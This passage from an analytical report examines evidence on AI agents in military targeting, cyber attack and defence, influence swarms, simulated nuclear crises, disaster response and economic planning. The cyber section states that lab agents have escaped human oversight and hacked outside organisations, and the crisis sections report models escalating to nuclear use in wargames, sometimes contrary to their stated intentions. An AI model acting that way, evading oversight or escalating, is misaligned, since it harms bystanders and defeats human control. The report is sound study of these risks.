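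Reuters also described a DeepSeek-based planning system from Xi'an Technological University. Its developers reported that it assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. That estimate allows the humans about 17 seconds per scenario, or just under six minutes if twenty planners divide them up. No staff plans a battle that quickly, so the system was probably doing something much simpler than a staff does. The quality of its assessments matters more than their speed, and the reported figures don't measure it.

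In June 2024, the South China Morning Post reported that researchers at a Chinese military college had built an "AI commander" to replace senior officers in large computer war games, and had confined it to the laboratory. Such a system could help to train officers and test plans. It might eventually become the "command brain" that Scale AI warns about, but it is still far from something a military staff would trust in a war.

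The United States seems to be ahead in experience, because China has not fought a major war since 1979 and has nothing comparable to the American record in Iran. The gap in software is harder to judge, because Chinese laboratories have reasons to exaggerate their success and American contractors have reasons to accept their claims.

### Agents that attack and defend networks

Cyber operations suit agents better than most military work, because agents can carry out operations as well as plan them. Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build agents for particular jobs, such as analysing network traffic. By October it had designed an entire protection team of agents, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). The agents train in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no damage. People check and retrain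 them, then gradually let them work in the Army's network.

Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, says that none of the agents has exceeded its limits. He gave no figures for the intrusions they have caught or missed. Still, this is the clearest case so far of a military testing agents and then putting them to real work, and the step-by-step approach seems sensible.

Project Griffin would go further, with agents that read the Army's network sensors and act against intruders automatically. Only two of more than 100 submissions remained by mid-October. An Army official warned companies that badly secured agents would make matters worse, because an enemy could attack the agents themselves (DefenseScoop, *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*, 2026).

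The Army also wants agents that attack. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026), published in The Intercept, draws on documents about a programme called ECHOTRIBBLE, whose agents are meant to move through an opponent's computer systems on their own, "identifying and neutralizing" targets. Army Cyber Command circulated one of the documents to potential contractors, so it is evidence of an intention, not of a working weapon. David Krueger, a machine learning professor who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that the idea was "incredibly dangerous" because AI systems have already attacked systems that were not their targets. Agents from leading laboratories have escaped human oversight and hacked outside organisations, and a military agent that did the same to a neutral country's hospital could start a crisis.

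The models are now good enough for either job, but their performance is uneven. Nichols, who has commanded airmen and runs agents as a hobby, reviewed METR's results for Claude Mythos Preview. The model wrote working software attacks that would take an expert a day, and it solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts. It also failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner raised the subject of what such a model could do to classified systems. Judging that would require knowing what access the model started with, whether anyone was defending the systems, and how often it failed.

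Whether this ability favours attack or defence depends largely on how quickly defenders make repairs. Suppose both sides discover a flaw on the same day. The attacker needs 20 days to build a working attack and the defender needs 30 days to install a fix everywhere, so the network is exposed for 10 days. If agents cut the attacker's time to one day but repairs still take 30, the exposure grows to 29 days. If agents also cut repairs to one day, the exposure disappears.

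By that measure the Pentagon is poorly prepared. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who leads the defence of its networks, says decades of delayed maintenance have left them in "potential peril" (DefenseScoop, *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’*, 2026).

Attackers can also tolerate more failure. An agent that succeeds once in ten tries has a 96% chance of at least one success in 30 independent tries, while a defensive agent that wrongly cuts off one in ten legitimate users would be useless. But defenders can search their own code before an enemy sees it, and a good repair blocks every later attack on the same flaw. Agents therefore probably help attackers more for now, especially against old and neglected systems, but may give the advantage to defenders who can rebuild quickly.

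### Influence operations

Agent swarms could also influence people's opinions. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, Science, 2026) describes groups of agents that keep lasting identities, pursue a common goal in varied voices and adapt to the replies they get, across several platforms and with little human direction. One operator might run thousands of such personas and create a false impression that most people agree. This is mainly a projection. The documented evidence is limited to deepfakes in several 2024 election campaigns, laboratory studies in which language models changed firmly held beliefs, and a pro-Kremlin network that seems to publish articles mainly for AI models to absorb in training. The paper also notes that 1% of users saw 70% of the content in Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.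 Agents make such campaigns cheaper and harder to detect, but researchers still have to show that they persuade enough people outside a laboratory to matter. The paper recommends continuous monitoring for unnatural coordination between accounts, with public audits, which would at least show how common the swarms are.

### From faster planning to military advantage

The Iran campaign supports part of the American case for speed. Maven very probably helped the same number of staff process more targets, but it is less clear how much that contributed to the outcome.

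Faster planning soon stops making strikes much faster. Suppose finding a target and planning a strike takes ten hours, and flying there takes two. If the fivefold and tenfold improvements multiply, finding and planning take 12 minutes, and the whole operation falls from 12 hours to 2 hours 12 minutes. Another fiftyfold improvement would save less than 12 minutes, so a rival whose agents are a year behind would be at almost no disadvantage in this task.

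Maven's speed doesn't seem to have set the pace of the campaign. After the first day, the United States struck an average of about 320 targets a day, a third of the first day's total, although it had the same software. Planners had presumably prepared many of the first day's targets well in advance. Later they had to find new ones, and aircraft and weapons had to keep up. Commanders may also have wanted fewer strikes.

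**Supplies** matter more as planning gets cheaper. Even at the price of Fable 5.2's output tokens, 20 billion tokens would cost $800,000, less than one Tomahawk cruise missile. A military that can plan more strikes than it has missiles for would gain more from another missile factory than from another thousand agents. Stanley worries instead about computing capacity, and told a conference that his biggest fear was "can we keep up?" with demand.

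Bad data does more damage when targeting is faster. On the first day of the war on Iran, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a preliminary military assessment that intelligence maps still showed the building as part of a base. By that account, the school had also been put on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Both accounts may be right, since people made the mapping error and a faster process left less time to find it.

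With fewer staff, there is less time to check each target. In one day, 2,000 people working around the clock have 48 hours of labour for each of 1,000 targets, while 20 people have 29 minutes. Many more than 20 people worked on the Iran campaign, so this is not an estimate of what happened there. But the efficiency that the 18th Airborne Corps demonstrated also means 99% fewer people who might notice that a target is a school. A fault in a shared map that goes unnoticed for two days can affect 68 strikes at a pace of 34 a day, and 680 at ten times that pace.

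The same staff could use the time they save to check targets more carefully. Stanley hopes for this in what he calls the best human-machine team, where people and software catch each other's errors. The technology allows it, but a commander who measures success in targets per day will probably use the time for more targets. Klare quotes a researcher who fears that approval could become a formality because people tend to trust the machine's output.

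**An opponent that adapts** can remove much of the advantage. It can move its launchers more often, build decoys that image-recognition software classifies as real, or plant false reports for agents to summarise. It can also attack the computers, as Iran did when it struck commercial data centres in the Gulf. A capable opponent would also have its own agents. Iran had far weaker air defences and a far smaller air force than the United States, which could have expected to control the sky even without Maven. The campaign is therefore poor evidence about a war with China.

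### One operation or the whole contest

Success in an operation is also different from success in a war. A critique in Defense One (2026) accepts that Maven may bring "operational excellence" but sees no "causal mechanism" connecting the targets to the war's aims. The 2003 invasion of Iraq gives this view some support. American forces took Baghdad in three weeks with the 2,000-person targeting cell that Maven's users now try to match, but stayed in Iraq for more than eight years. In the Iran war, the 13,000 targets included more than 2,000 command sites and 1,500 air defence sites. Yet in mid-October The Intercept was still asking whether Democrats in Congress would force an end to the war.

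Maven has so far shown an advantage in processing information during one campaign against a weaker state. This is very useful to the soldiers who have it, but it is very far from a decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed rival.

The Department could learn much more from records it probably already has. For a sample of strikes, it could publish how long passed between the first sighting, the commander's decision and the strike. Independent reviewers could check a random sample of 1,000 of the 13,000 targets against what was there. A sample of that size would make it easy to tell an error rate of 1% from one of 3%, and to compare the rates on busy and quiet days.

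The dispute with Anthropic has made another comparison possible, because Maven relied on Claude for its language tools. Staffs could run the same exercise with Claude, with its replacement and with no language model, keeping Maven's maps and databases in all three. This would show how much agents contribute and how much comes from better-organised data, which the published figures never separate. If the staff without a language model did nearly as well, a state could get most of the benefit by connecting its databases and would have little reason to race for the newest model.

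The exercise should also include an opposing team that has agents a year older and may use decoys, and both teams should have a limited stock of missiles. Besides counting targets, the organisers would have to measure whether the team with better agents achieved its objective, and whether it still did so in the fifth round, after its opponent had learned how it fights.

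## What the evidence says about crisis management

The Iran campaign provides evidence about fighting a war, but crisis management is partly about avoiding one. It covers both crises between states and natural disasters, which have little in common. In a crisis between states, each government has to guess what the other intends, and the other reacts to whatever it does, whereas a hurricane does not react to what governments do. Almost all the evidence on AI in crises between states comes from simulations. The evidence on disasters includes real-world results, but they come from forecasting models, not agents.

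### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most detailed simulation so far, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

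The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war and were described to the models only in words. Any nuclear action, even a verbal warning, carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that raised it by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident was told it was accidental. Twelve games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and nine could run for up to 40 turns.

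| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won without a deadline | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| Games won with a deadline | 33% | 75% | 38% |
| Reached "tactical use" or higher | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Reached a strategic nuclear threat or higher | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Reached strategic nuclear war | 0% | 14%, by accident | 7% |

At least one side reached "tactical use" in 95% of the games. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions, and no model chose any of the eight options that conceded something, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline, crossing the tactical threshold in all of them, compared with 17% of its games without one.

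The rules of the game explain some of these alarming results. The side that escalated further gained territory, and enough territory won the game, so a side that conceded usually lost something and got nothing in return. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a model would advise against a concession that might end a real crisis. The deadline games also differed in more than their deadlines. According to the instructions for one of them, whoever struck first would probably survive and hesitation meant annihilation. Payne accepts that the design cannot fully separate time pressure from the rest of the scenario. The category "tactical use" also seems to include two higher steps that only threaten cities, so fewer games may have involved an actual strike than the label suggests.

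A LessWrong post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that the accident rule caused two of the three all-out wars, and that both games ended before anyone could explain what had happened. Accidents happened in 86% of games, about what one would expect from the settings. If each side takes ten nuclear-level actions, each with a 10% risk of an accident, the chance of at least one accident is 88%. The real-world rate is unknown but presumably far lower.

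### The model or the game?

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a very different result. The two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute and let them set their own goals and describe their moves freely. The players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. They avoided it again after one side, Red, received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

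They played each version only a few times, and their set-up differed from Payne's in both the goals and the free choice of moves, so they can't tell which difference mattered. Others blame the models' training. In War on the Rocks, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie argue that the training texts are full of deterrence theory and coercion, with much less on how to calm a crisis. A government would want to know which explanation is right because it can quickly rewrite a goal, but if the training texts are the cause, every model it could buy may have the same bias.

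### Advice on a single decision

In practice, an AI adviser is more likely to face a single question than to run a whole crisis. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), conducted for CSIS and Scale AI, tested how models answer such questions. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, which the researchers expanded into 9,514 prompts by varying the country and the wording. Eight models answered each prompt five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but the models recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22% of answers.

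The figures of under 2% and 95% don't contradict each other, because the first is a share of answers and the second is a share of games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, or about 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it at least once. An adviser that is almost always restrained can therefore be dangerous in a long crisis. The remaining gap between 47% and 95% probably comes from Payne's rules and scenarios.

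The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% of the prompts the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff that asks once may get a recommendation that depends a good deal on chance. Asking five times takes little effort and lets a commander see whether the answers disagree.

The country a model advised affected its answers more than the wording of the prompt did. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States. This gap isn't necessarily bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. Sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising the option of a strategic strike made a significant difference for only three models, of at most 8 percentage points.

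The earlier *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite pattern across countries. Seven models answered 66,473 questions based on 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. When the only choices were to use force or not, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2 72B and the smallest Llama model recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but no model did so for China, India or Russia. When the researchers added threatening force as a third option, Gemini mostly chose that instead.

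The two benchmarks tested different models on different questions, so both results can be right. But if a ministry had tested its adviser in 2025 and corrected for a tendency to recommend force to Washington, that correction might have been wrong a year later. Developers have since replaced most of the models in all these experiments with stronger ones, which may behave differently again.

### Comparisons with people

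A model's escalation rate means little unless we know what people would do in the same situation, and the nuclear benchmark includes no human answers for comparison.

Two experiments from 2024 started this line of work. In *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models run invented nations. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. The longer paper, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), notes that models other than GPT-4 rarely de-escalated even in neutral scenarios, whereas people in similar games tend to be more cautious.

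*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts, 214 of them in the latest version, in a simulated two-move crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended on whether they simulated a discussion among the players or only stated the team's decision. The simulated players hardly responded to each other, which is a reason to doubt that a team of agents would reach better decisions through debate.

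A newer study, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), gave six models the briefings and options that groups of students had used in four crisis exercises. The models matched the students' choices 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so random picks would match 17% to 33% of the time, about as often as the models did in the second round.

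The fall may be smaller than it looks, because the exercise with the highest agreement, about a wildfire in the United States, had only one round. Its 18 decisions therefore count only in the first-round results. Gemini matched 34 of 63 decisions in that round. If those included all 18 wildfire decisions, it matched 36% of the others, only slightly more than its 33% in the second round.

A model that matches students may still give bad advice. Experts are a better baseline, but like students they know that nobody will die if they make a mistake in a game. Payne suggests that fear helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962 and that models may lack anything like it. League and Dawson add that games push human players towards action. Games may therefore make both people and models look bolder than they would be in a real crisis, though not necessarily by the same amount.

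*Playing the Adversary*, from George Mason University's National Security Institute, describes a game set in the Arctic in which AI played Russia against NATO defence attachés. The AI put realistic pressure on the attachés through economic coercion and deniable operations. It was much weaker at simulating leaders' psychology and volatile, personal decisions, which are often what governments most need to predict.

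None of these experiments tested a swarm that advises a human staff. The nearest evidence on how people take advice comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), in which 236 West Point cadets and 702 young members of the public had seven or ten seconds to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants then received advice, sometimes wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Cadets changed theirs about 40% less often than the public. They were nearly twice as likely to change when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a person or a machine.

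Kahn and colleagues cautiously attribute the difference between the cadets and the public to military education. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. They got 77% right during practice. The public got 52%, which is close to guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The result is still encouraging, but an officer who can check the shape of a wing in seconds can't check a swarm's forecast of another government's intentions.

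### How two precautions can become a crisis

Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) names short decision times and high stress as key features of a nuclear crisis. Agents could shorten those times further, which may help the faster side in a war. In a crisis, though, both sides may need that time to discover their mistakes.

Suppose that two rival countries, A and B, both use agent swarms to watch each other.

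1. A expects a typhoon. Its navy sends ships to sea so that the storm does not catch them in port, its army cancels leave, and its hospitals stock up on blood.
2. Three of B's sub-agents each report one of these facts correctly. B's orchestrator combines them and puts the chance that A is preparing an attack at 72%.
3. B's duty officer approves the precaution that the swarm recommends and moves mobile missile launchers out of their bases.
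4. A's swarm sees the launchers move while A's fleet is at sea, and concludes that B may be about to strike the fleet. A's officer approves arming the aircraft.
5. B's swarm sees armed aircraft and treats them as confirmation.

All this could take two hours. The first mistake is to treat the three facts as independent, which is how B's orchestrator reaches 72%. Suppose it starts from a 2% chance of an attack, and each fact is five times as likely before an attack as on an ordinary day. Three independent facts would raise the odds 125-fold, and the chance to 72%. But the typhoon caused all three, so they should count as roughly one fact, which gives 9%. Once somebody notices the typhoon, the chance is back near 2%.

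The best place for a human pause is between steps 2 and 3, because B has not yet done anything that A can see. In an hour, an officer could phone the weather service to ask what is happening off A's coast, or phone A's navy. B could wake its missile crews in the meantime without A noticing. If the attack were real, B would lose an hour. A pause is less useful after step 4, because each side now has real evidence of the other's preparations and has to explain its own.

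An officer approved every military move in this example, so human approval alone does not provide a pause. The officer won't learn about the typhoon by rereading a summary that puts the chance at 72%, and needs time and a source of information outside the swarm. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues' nuclear benchmark, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to keep AI out of launch decisions. These commitments do not cover the earlier steps, where this crisis began.

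A government also cannot rely on the agents to warn it of danger. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote that both sides might be "misreading defensive preparations as offensive first-strike positioning", and it de-escalated. In another, it described a dangerous spiral but still ordered several nuclear strikes, on the grounds that backing down would look weak.

### The case for better information

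Agents could also prevent this crisis. A sub-agent assigned to find innocent explanations would discover the typhoon in seconds, and could check whether A's ships had left port before previous storms. A tired officer might do neither. People also make fatal mistakes by rejecting correct information from machines. Kahn and colleagues recount how the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes, under extreme stress, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the ship's combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian.

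Some evidence suggests that models can predict an opponent's moves. In Payne's games, Claude's predictions were close to the opponent's actual move 66% of the time. But some of its wrong predictions came at critical moments. In one game, Claude was close to victory a turn before the deadline, mistook GPT-5.2's restraint for weakness, and lost to a nuclear threat it had not expected.

Better information helps most when a government has missed a fact, such as a storm. It helps less when both sides know the facts but doubt each other's intentions, because a launcher leaving its base for protection looks the same as one leaving to attack. As with targeting, a staff could use the time agents save to check their work. If a task takes 24 hours and agents cut that to one, officers could spend six hours verifying the result and still finish 17 hours sooner. But each government has to believe the other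 will wait too.

### Hurricanes

AI has a much better record at forecasting the storms themselves. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. Google DeepMind published its own model in Nature in August 2026. On average, its three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day ones, and the center ranks it among its best tools, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026). Michael Lowry reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026) that, in the 2026 season up to 6 September, the model predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days, and predicted their strength about as well. These results cover only part of one season, but the forecasters could not choose the test, and the forecasts were checked against what the storms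 did.

An extra day of warning can matter a great deal. A hospital that needs 60 hours to move its patients can't wait for a reliable two-day forecast, but an equally reliable three-day forecast leaves it 12 hours to spare. Predicting a storm's path more accurately also means fewer needless evacuations. If officials have to warn 600 kilometres of coast because they don't know where a storm will land, and that length is proportional to the forecast error, a 30% smaller error reduces it to 420 kilometres.

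But this is a forecasting model, not an agent. It makes predictions from weather data, and people still issue the warnings. It does not decide which hospital to evacuate first, find the buses or call the drivers.

### Agents in disaster response

There is very little field evidence on agents that do those jobs. The closest example is military. During the Iran war, US Transportation Command built a morning summary that replaced hours of staff work. Relief agencies also track cargo and delays, so a similar tool would probably help them, but it only summarises information and does not dispatch trucks. None of the four agents that the UAE reportedly launched in May was for emergencies.

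The wildfire exercise in Solopova and colleagues' study gives some reason for optimism, since models' choices matched people's more closely there than in contests between states. Players represented organisations that mostly shared the same goal, such as the Red Cross, the federal emergency agency and a power company. Still, the student players only picked actions from a list and did not have to work out practical details, such as which roads the fire had left open.

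Some parts of disaster logistics suit a swarm. Separate agents could check stocks at 40 shelters, read road reports and match requests to supplies. The gain depends on how much of the delay comes from planning. If water takes 30 hours to reach a shelter, and six of those hours are spent finding out who needs it, perfect agents would save a fifth of the time. The other 24 hours depend on trucks, fuel and roads. A disaster may also cut the power and data links that the agents need.

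The best-known success of automated monitoring in public health came before today's AI agents. In the last days of 2019, software that scans news reports picked up unusual pneumonia cases in Wuhan, at about the same time as ProMED, a warning service run by human experts. Most governments did little for weeks, and a warning from an agent a day earlier would probably not have changed that.

### Who gains

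Forecasts are easy to share. The National Hurricane Center publishes its own for every country in a storm's path, and any number of countries can use the same forecast. In the typhoon example, a forecast that both governments trusted would have made the fleet's departure easier to understand. The state with the best weather model gains prestige and perhaps some influence, but little advantage over its rivals. A company could restrict access to its model, though that would be hard to justify during a hurricane.

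An early lead in buying emergency supplies brings a country a real gain, but at others' expense. If an epidemic leaves the world short of an antibiotic, the health ministry whose agents detect the shortage first can buy up the stock, and other countries go without because the total supply has not grown. If every ministry has such agents, they may simply bid up the price faster. By contrast, agents that help a country use its own trucks and warehouses better would harm nobody, and other countries could copy the method.

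### What would settle it

League and Dawson have proposed the obvious first experiment on crises between states. It would run one scenario a few hundred times with the same model, varying only whether the players are assigned goals and whether they choose their actions from a menu. This would show how much of the escalation comes from the way the game is set up.

It is harder to establish how agents affect human decisions. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes randomised crisis games from early 2023, in which players with at least ten years' experience had different information about a rival's AI. *Snow Globe Multi Player AI System* (2025), published by the CIA, describes games in which people play alongside or against AI characters. Researchers could combine the two approaches by randomly assigning experienced teams to work without agents, with agents, or with agents and a compulsory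 pause. The other side's moves should be harmless in half of the games and the start of an attack in the other half, so that the researchers can count both false alarms and missed warnings. To tell a false-alarm rate of 20% from one of 40%, they would need about 80 harmless games for each arrangement, which is expensive for a wargame but far less expensive than a war started by mistake.

For civil emergencies, a government could introduce agents in randomly chosen districts a year before the others, giving every district the same data and the same number of trucks. It would then measure how long supplies took to arrive and how many people went without. Agencies should also record the agents' recommendations before anyone knows the outcome, as forecasters do with storms.

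## Can agent systems improve economic planning?

An agency that divides water among 40 shelters is planning a small economy for a few days. Some people think that agents could plan a whole country's economy, and that a state able to do this would outproduce its rivals. According to Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, Alibaba founder Jack Ma predicted in 2016 that access to data would make the planned economy grow. A University at Buffalo essay quotes the legal scholar Feng Xiang, who thinks AI offers the first real alternative to market signals.

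In economic planning, a central authority decides what to produce, where, and with which materials. A government that forecasts demand for antibiotics, or issues a factory permit in a week instead of six months, leaves those decisions to other people. States now use agents mostly for forecasting or administration, and success at either is only weak evidence that agents can improve planning.

### The calculation debate

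In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) argued that a state that owned all the means of production could not allocate them rationally. Suppose a health ministry has to choose between glass bottles for an antibiotic, which take more gas to make, and plastic ones, which take more oil. Engineers can list the quantities, but without prices nobody can compare cubic metres of gas with barrels of oil. Prices come from trade between owners, and a fully socialist economy has only one owner. Mises aimed his argument at that extreme case, and a ministry in a mostly private economy can still look up the price of gas.

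The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that a planning board could find prices by trial and error. Suppose two state plants must make 90 units between them. Making *q* units costs *q*²/2 at plant A and *q*² at plant B, so the next unit costs about *q* at A and 2*q* at B. The board announces a price and tells each plant to expand output until its next unit would cost that price.

- At a price of 40, A makes 40 and B makes 20. They are 30 short, so the board raises the price.
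- At 80, they make 80 and 40, which is 30 too many, so the board lowers it.
- At 60, they make 60 and 30, exactly the 90 that the board wants.

The total cost is 2,700, and no other split is cheaper. The last unit costs 60 at both plants, so moving it from one to the other would save nothing. Lange later called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age" and thought a computer could solve such equations in under half a second. In 1962 Victor Glushkov proposed a computer network to run the whole Soviet economy. The proposal worried US officials enough that the CIA set up a taskforce. According to Cosmos Institute, the Soviet authorities were put off by the price, more than a trillion dollars in today's money.

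In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek objected that nobody could give the planning board the numbers for its equations. Much of the knowledge that matters concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle today or which half-empty ship could take more cargo. This knowledge is scattered among millions of people, changes daily, and is lost when officials combine it into statistics. The philosopher Michael Polanyi later added that people know some things they can't put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle.

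In Hayek's example, a source of tin fails, the price rises, and users all over the world economise, though hardly any of them know what happened. They can judge from the price alone how scarce tin has become, and they know better than any ministry where they can do without it. Hayek therefore wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot".

Faster computers would have helped Lange's planning board, but they would not have overcome Hayek's objection that planners lack people's local knowledge. AI might overcome it if it can collect that knowledge.

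### Can AI bring local knowledge to the centre?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI can increasingly improve economic planning. A retailer's headquarters can learn from till records which customers prefer peppermint ice cream, and a model trained on transcripts can learn the habits of the best staff. AI also lets headquarters process much more of this information at once.

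Their formal model has a headquarters and two local managers. If the managers' knowledge cannot leave their heads, it is always better for them to own the equipment, because ownership gives them more reason to invest effort. If the knowledge can move, central ownership is better whenever

λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both sites together, and α is the share of the effort's value that the manager could realise alone. If α is 0.2, centralising is worthwhile once coordination raises the value of effort by more than 60%.

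A second version has *N* sites, of which headquarters can handle only *K*:

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With 100 sites, α at 0.2 and coordination that makes effort 50% more valuable, centralising is certain to be better in the model if headquarters can handle at least 81 sites. It may also be better below that number. AI helps by raising *K*, the number of sites headquarters can handle. But a state could not raise *K* just by adding agents, because a plan for coal, steel and railways is one closely linked problem, and Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents did badly on tasks of that kind.

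The evidence comes from companies. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart's central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig connect this rise with information technology, although cheaper imports and mergers could also explain some of it.

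All these companies bought their flour and shelving at market prices, and would have gone bankrupt if their plans had kept losing money. Saifedean Ammous makes this point in Property and Freedom Society's *Ammous Debunking the AI Can Solve the Socialist Calculation Problem Nonsense* (2026), where he argues that Amazon can plan for hundreds of millions of people, while socialism failed in tiny Estonia, because Amazon and its suppliers have property rights. He considers the amount of knowledge irrelevant. It surely matters to some extent, but his argument does show why Walmart is a poor model for a state that owns everything.

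AI could also have the opposite effect. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's paper, Goldfarb points out that much unspoken knowledge is held at headquarters. For example, staff at a café franchise's headquarters know how to advertise and manage suppliers. If AI gives that knowledge to someone who runs a single café, that person may no longer need the franchise. Goldfarb also questions whether a model of firms supports conclusions about command economies.

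A state that plans its economy with agents would be competing with rivals whose firms all have agents too. To gain an advantage, it would need agents to improve central planning more than they improve markets.

### The Austrian reply

Austrian school economists, who follow Mises and Hayek, have several answers to the argument from AI. Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation* distinguishes computation from calculation. A computer can process data about glass and plastic, but calculation means comparing what people would give up for each, and those preferences have to come from people. This is true, but it doesn't rule out a planner that asks people what they prefer or observes what they buy.

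A stronger reply is that some knowledge does not exist until somebody acts. Cosmos Institute gives the example of the Walkman, which Akio Morita launched in 1979 over the objections of the rest of Sony. Surveys had found no demand for a tape player that could not record. People began to want one partly because it existed, so no survey in 1978 could have found that demand, however capable the system analysing it. Mises Wire makes the same argument against using language models to simulate an economy.

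A planner could fund experiments, and agents would make it cheaper to design a hundred new products. But the planner would still need to let people try ideas it considers bad, and to stop paying for the ones that fail. Markets cut off failures fairly reliably because investors run out of money, but ministries find it harder to stop funding them.

Cosmos Institute is less convincing about skills that it thinks machines cannot acquire. It argues that no amount of processing power would let a machine sense, as a bank manager can, that a borrower is hiding something. Yet it concedes that Polanyi once used driving as an example of unspoken skill, and cars now drive themselves. An argument that relies on machines being unable to acquire a particular skill may therefore not hold for long.

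*A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every economy and every policy goal, whether some allocation achieves the goal. This does not rule out an algorithm that finds a good plan for one country, which is all a ministry would need. Similarly, no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, but engineers still manage to check particular programs.

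The AI company Thinking Machines agrees with Hayek that central planning failed because productive knowledge is local and fleeting, not because of a lack of intelligence, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the economics blogger DBx (2026).

### When a plant lies

People may misreport what they know to the centre, even when it is easy to communicate, because they gain from doing so. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model leaves out this problem, since its managers choose how hard to work but never send headquarters false figures.

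Suppose the two plants now report their costs and the planner refunds them. Plant A claims its costs are *q*², the same as B's, when they are really half that. The planner's computer correctly works out that two identical plants should make 45 units each.

| | Honest report | False report |
|---|---|---|
| Output of A and B | 60 and 30 | 45 and 45 |
| True cost at A | 1,800 | 1,012.5 |
| True cost at B | 900 | 2,025 |
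| Total true cost | 2,700 | 3,037.5 |
| Refund that A keeps | 0 | 1,012.5 |

The country pays 12.5% more for the same 90 units, while A does less work and keeps a hidden surplus. A computer a million times faster would produce the same bad plan, because a split of 45 and 45 is correct for the wrong numbers it was given. Lange's trial and error doesn't prevent this either. If A responds to each price as a high-cost plant would, the board settles on a price of 90, and A's profit rises from 1,800 to about 3,040. Soviet managers had a related reason to hide capacity, since a factory that beat its target could expect a higher one the next year.

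Private ownership alone would not make A honest. If A and B were private firms and the only suppliers, A could hold back output to push up the price. In a healthy market, a third plant with low costs would stop this by taking the orders.

A planner can also pay plants to report their costs honestly. In a Groves mechanism, the state pays A the amount that A's production saves on B's costs. Without A, plant B would have to make all 90 units at a cost of 8,100. If A reports honestly, B's share costs 900, so A receives 7,200 and makes a profit of 5,400. If A lies, B's share costs 2,025, and A's profit falls to 5,062.5. The lie costs A 337.5, the same amount it costs the country. But even when A reports honestly, the state pays it four times its true costs, and the method fails if the plants agree on their lies in advance.

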